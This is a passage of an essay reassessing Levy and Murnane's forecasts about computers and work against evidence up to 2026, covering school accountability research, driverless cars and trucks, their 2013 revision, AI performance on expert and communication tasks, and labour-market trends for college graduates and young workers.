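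Downey was right that there was little evidence for standards-based reform in 2005. The federal No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, soon let researchers study such reform on a much larger scale.

No Child Left Behind applied to every state, so there was no unaffected state to use as a comparison. But the law made less difference in states that already held schools accountable. Dee and Jacob (2009), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared how test scores changed in those states and in states that were new to accountability. By 2007 the law had raised the average mathematics score of fourth-graders by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 59th percentile. Eighth-graders also improved in mathematics, particularly in groups that had been doing badly. Dee and Jacob found no evidence of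 gains in reading in either grade.

This is much better evidence than the Murphy School's scores because it includes a comparison. It supports Levy and Murnane on one of their two enabling skills but not the other. The gains in mathematics may not come from testing and accountability alone, because Jacob and Dee (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, also found that the law led school districts to spend significantly more.

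The Youth Policy Lab's *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a ‘Generation-Long Decline’* recounts critics' complaints that under the law schools taught to the test and spent less time on other subjects, including social studies. If they did, they cut back on the lessons in which a pupil might learn to reason about the Spanish Armada. Pupils would then have improved their mathematics scores but lost some of the wider skills that Levy and Murnane wanted them to learn.

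Murnane continued to study the Massachusetts reforms. *Lifting all boats?* (Papay, Mantil and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, followed students there through school and into work. Of those who took the state's tenth-grade tests in 2003, 32 percent had graduated from a four-year college seven years later. The figure for the 2011 group was 42 percent, according to the Annenberg Institute's summary, although that group included many more low-income students and English learners. College graduation is closer than test scores to what Levy and Murnane cared about. But a rise within one state can't show how much of the improvement came from standards, since students in other states may also have become more likely to finish college.

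In May 2026 researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Dartmouth reopened the argument over accountability. They found that American scores in mathematics and reading began falling in 2013, seven years before the pandemic, after two decades of progress (Donald, *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*, 2026). Around that time, the federal government was releasing states from parts of No Child Left Behind. It gave 38 states waivers for the 2012–13 school year, and Congress replaced the law in 2015. Thomas Kane, one of the Harvard researchers, says in Harvard CEPR's *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026) that districts learned around 2013 that "nobody was looking over their shoulders".

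Scores fell by similar amounts in states with and without waivers, K-12 Dive reports, although a larger fall would be expected in the states with waivers if the waivers had caused the decline. The researchers respond that the comparison is less informative because accountability was also breaking down in states where the old law still applied, but they accept that a direct link is hard to establish. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center disputes the premise that the 2015 law ended test-based accountability, arguing that the law instead made the states responsible for it. Teenagers' use of social media was also growing quickly at the time. The share who said they were online "almost constantly" rose from about one in four in 2014–15 to nearly half by 2022.

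## How the argument fared from 2010 to 2026

Levy and Murnane's example of a truck driver turning left met its first serious test in October 2010, when Google announced that it had built cars that could drive themselves. Google's *What we're driving at* (2010) reports that the cars had covered over 140,000 miles with trained operators on board, including trips down Lombard Street in San Francisco, across the Golden Gate Bridge and around Lake Tahoe. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Secretly Tests Autonomous Cars In Traffic* (2010) adds that the operators took control only occasionally, and that the seven cars had driven 1,000 miles with no human intervention. The only accident happened when another vehicle hit a Google car from behind at a traffic light.

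The news surprised even some people who followed the industry. Two weeks earlier, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had told a technology conference that cars should drive themselves. Fortune's *Would you let Google drive you to work* (2010) recounts how its writer and a colleague laughed about the remark. Sebastian Thrun, the engineer behind the project, thought deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google's self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010).

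### Brynjolfsson and McAfee's verdict

The best-known criticism of the book came from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who were both at MIT. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), they contrasted Levy and Murnane's truck-driver passage with Google's announcement to show how much recent advances had surprised people. In "Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines", an article based on their book in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, they call the 2004 work thoroughly researched and point out that the evidence of the time supported it. In 2004, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle got less than eight miles.

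In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that *The New Division of Labor* was "by far the best research and thinking on ..." when it came out. Nicholas Carr, who is much more critical of automation, also recalls the argument as convincing in a passage from *The Glass Cage* that appears on Farnam Street, where he says that the idea of reducing all of driving to lines of code "seemed ludicrous".

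Brynjolfsson and McAfee overstate the claims they criticise. They write that the book treats driving as impossible to automate, but the passage they quote says only that software to do it was enormously difficult to write "at present". They also say that Levy and Murnane reserved pattern recognition for people, but the 2004 article had already assigned the simple kind to computers. Even with both corrections, the forecast about driving was wrong, because Levy and Murnane expected the difficulty to last long enough to matter for jobs.

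### Driverless taxis and trucks in late 2026

Google's project became Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that it operated in 15 American cities by October 2026. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to regulators' data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. With that many rides, Waymo's computers routinely turn left across traffic.

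Waymo still needs people to handle exceptions. Its remote staff helped cars in California about 162,000 times between July and September, or roughly once every 200 miles. The arrangement resembles the airport kiosk that sends unusual passengers to a desk agent. It also remains expensive. Hong reports that the division of Alphabet (Google's parent company) that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same quarter, although these figures include other businesses.

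Driverless trucks are further behind. Aurora runs them on the 240 miles of interstate between Dallas and Houston. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, describes one truck letting cars in from a ramp and another changing lanes to give room to a truck on the shoulder. Aurora's vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, and a large freight carrier had agreed to take 500 of them. But CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that Aurora's second-quarter revenue was only $2 million and that it planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. A fleet of that size is too small to noticeably change how many Americans drive trucks for a living.

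California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and a competitor, Kodiak. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed. Levy and Murnane's forecast was wrong about how soon a computer could drive, but driverless trucks had little effect on drivers' jobs for more than two decades after the book came out.

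### The 2013 revision

Levy and Murnane returned to the subject in July 2013, in a paper for the think tank Third Way. Levy and Murnane (2013), in *Dancing with Robots*, state that a computer can take over a task from a person when it meets two conditions:

- **The information condition.** People can identify all the information the task requires and get it into a form that computers can process.
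- **The processing condition.** People can express the processing of that information in rules, which may be deductive (logical steps) or inductive (equations estimated from past cases).

Both ideas were in their earlier work, but inductive rules had not been part of their definition of a routine task. They had earlier defined a routine mental task as one "well described by logical rules", a wording Gray and Suri quote in *Ghost Work*. In 2013 they wrote "well described by deductive or inductive rules" instead. Under the 2013 definition, a task can be routine even if the people who do it don't know how they do it, as long as someone has enough past cases to estimate a rule.

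The mortgage software in the 2004 book shows how the conditions work. A loan application meets the information condition because it contains the relevant facts in usable form, including the borrower's credit history and savings and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. No set of logical steps can predict default from these facts, but the software meets the processing condition by using an equation that statisticians estimated from old loans.

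A simple if-then rule would do badly here because how much one weakness matters depends on everything else in the application. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thin savings add 1.5 to an applicant's score, the weighted total that the equation turns into a probability of default. That raises the risk from 0.7 percent to 2.9 percent for someone whose score was −5, and from 4.7 percent to 18 percent for someone at −3. The equation handles this without anyone writing a separate rule for each combination. In the 2013 account, a mortgage broker then decides whether the risk is acceptable, drawing on experience and sometimes on other information.

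Levy and Murnane illustrate a task that fails the information condition with a driver who sees a softball roll into the street ten feet ahead. A laser detects an object three and a half inches across, which is not dangerous in itself. A newly licensed teenager might also drive on. An experienced driver brakes because a child often follows a ball. The driver knows this from memory, and measuring the ball, however accurately, does not reveal it.

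This obstacle is weaker than it looks, because the link between balls and children is a regularity in past cases, like the link between thin savings and default. Engineers could estimate it from enough recordings of streets. The computer's problem in 2013 was a lack of experience, and Levy and Murnane's own account of inductive rules explains how it might gain some.

Levy and Murnane saw the boundary between human and computer work moving. In 1962 an IBM machine had caused a sensation by recognising 16 spoken words, and by 2013 the iPhone's Siri could understand a request for a basketball score. But when they asked Siri whether a dog could jump over a house, it offered a list of kennels. Amazon likewise made customers click buttons and fill in boxes because software was bad at extracting an order from a chatty email. Levy and Murnane also kept "safely driving a truck" on their list of nonroutine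 tasks, three years after Google announced its self-driving car. They pointed out that the car depended on hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and on a human driver for emergencies.

### Models trained on text and images

The AI models of the 2020s extend the inductive rule far beyond the mortgage equation. Developers build a language model by having it predict the next word in an enormous collection of text and slightly adjusting its billions of weights to reduce its errors. Nobody has to choose fourteen relevant items beforehand. Training on images works similarly. Since people write constantly about children, balls, dogs and houses, a model that predicts their writing well also learns much of what Levy and Murnane called common sense, so the question about the dog is now easy. Developers then let models attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed, so the past cases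 no longer have to come from people. The processing condition still holds in the sense that a computer follows rules, but it excludes much less than it did in 2013. The information condition also excludes less, although it still matters for work that leaves little record, such as feeling whether a bolt is tight.

### AI and expert thinking

*Dancing with Robots* contains a good example of the kind of problem that Levy and Murnane thought people would still have to solve. A customer's air conditioning worked while the car was moving but blew warm air at traffic lights. The compressor, refrigerant and electrical signals all tested normal. A technician eventually found that someone repairing the car after a collision had swapped two wires on the radiator fan. Whenever the car stopped, the fan ran backwards and blew hot air onto the air conditioner. Levy and Murnane say that a mechanic solving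 this problem needs wide knowledge of cars and the ability to notice that one approach is failing and switch to another.

No standard test measures exactly this skill, but the Remote Labor Index comes fairly close. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 percent.

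Nobody wrote out rules for these projects, so the result is strong evidence against a lasting human monopoly on unscripted professional work. But the best model still failed on more than half of them. Freelance clients also usually know what they want before they hire anyone, whereas the mechanic had to find out what was wrong.

Medicine shows more clearly what happens when experts and computers work together. In "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening..." (*The Lancet*, 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The trial compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, with screening in which radiologists used AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared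 between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

This looks like Levy and Murnane's stent operation, where the computer made specialists better at their work. But interim results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The computer complemented the radiologist who made the decision and substituted for much of the second radiologist's reading. Whether hospitals need fewer radiologists depends on how many scans they want to read, which a trial of accuracy doesn't measure.

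### AI and complex communication

Levy and Murnane's 2013 example of complex communication is a Verizon employee who helps customers with faulty television and internet service. Finding the fault is only part of his job. If the problem is in the customer's own equipment, the customer has to pay for it and may suspect that the company is avoiding responsibility. The employee must then prove that the service is working, for instance by asking the customer to check whether a DVD player shows a picture.

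Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied very similar work in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A company gradually gave some of its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies in customer chats. The data covered 5,172 agents, most of whom worked without the assistant and served as the comparison group. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

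The researchers think the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else, including habits those agents may not be able to describe. People still sent the replies, so the study doesn't show how customers would have reacted to the model alone.

Persuasion is a harder case for Levy and Murnane, because they thought it depended on reading the other person's reactions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate short topics online with another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. The researchers found no clear difference between GPT-4 and people when it lacked those facts.

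An online debate with a stranger leaves out much of what makes selling difficult, because the participants had no money at stake, could not see each other's faces and had no reason to meet again. Still, GPT-4, an old model by 2026, had matched ordinary people at "conveying a particular interpretation" using text alone. Levy and Murnane's claim now depends more on whether customers, pupils and patients want to deal with a human than on whether a computer can find the right words.

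### Hollowing-out and college pay after 2004

Levy and Murnane use cash machines to argue that a computer that can do a task does not necessarily reduce the number of people in the job. Between 1990 and 2011, the number of American bank tellers grew by 8 percent even as the machines took over many deposits and withdrawals. Total employment grew by 18 percent, so tellers' share of it fell.

Hollowing-out continued for a few years after the book. Comparing 1979 with 2009, Levy and Murnane found that low-paid service work and well-paid professional work had both grown as shares of employment, while office and production jobs had shrunk. In 2004 they had expected work built around solving unstructured problems and handling new information to keep growing in importance. They later found that it had grown steadily from 1970 to 2000 and then levelled off for a decade, though their measure counts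 only movement between occupations and so misses changes within them, such as those in the secretary's job.

David Deming and Christopher Ong wrote *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025) with Lawrence Summers, who had endorsed the 2004 book. They found that the American labour market was no longer hollowing out, because growth in low-paid service jobs had stalled while highly paid employment kept rising. The share of workers in science, technology and engineering jobs had grown by more than half since 2010. Retail sales employment had fallen by a quarter in ten years, probably because people bought more online.

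Levy and Murnane's forecast has therefore held up better for high-paid jobs than for low-paid ones. Displaced clerks did not keep moving into a growing number of service jobs. The fall in retail jobs also supports their warning that customers who already know what they want don't need a salesperson. Well before computers could hold a conversation, they eliminated many of those jobs by letting customers buy without talking to anyone.

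The college pay gap also kept growing at first. In 1980 the average forty-year-old man with a bachelor's degree earned 26 percent more a week than a man of the same age with only a high school diploma. By 2009 the gap was 84 percent. For women it grew from 42 percent in 1979 to 78 percent. Roughly a third of the growth among men occurred because high school graduates' pay fell by 12 percent after inflation.

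Levy and Murnane attributed income inequality to national institutions, such as taxes and the way wages are set, as well as to computers. They noted that in 2010 the richest 1 percent of households received about 20 percent of all income in the United States but only 8 percent in Sweden, even though both countries used computers.

The gap has since stopped widening. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity* (2023) reported that the college premium had been flat or declining in recent years and had dropped notably since the pandemic. The change began before chatbots were in wide use, so AI can't have started it. The forecast of ever-rising rewards for educated workers had therefore weakened before AI began to do more of their tasks.

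### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers looking for an effect of AI on employment have concentrated on people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find that AI had put many people out of work across the economy.

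French data show a similar difference by age. The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI* that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Employers can hire fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff, which would barely change overall employment for some time.

Neither study can rule out other causes. Employers in exposed fields such as software also faced higher interest rates after 2022, and some had hired heavily during the pandemic. But the pattern fits poorly with Levy and Murnane's expectation that computers would hurt people in clerical and factory work and help those who had prepared for complicated office jobs.

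In the customer-support study, AI helped the least experienced agents most, which makes the pattern more puzzling. An employer could respond by hiring more beginners, who now become useful sooner, or by using the extra output to hire fewer. The early figures from the United States and France are closer to the second response. If that trend continues, it will also affect how people become experts. The mechanics in *Dancing with Robots* learned to handle strange faults by working on cars for years and talking to other technicians, which they could do only because a garage had first hired them as beginners.
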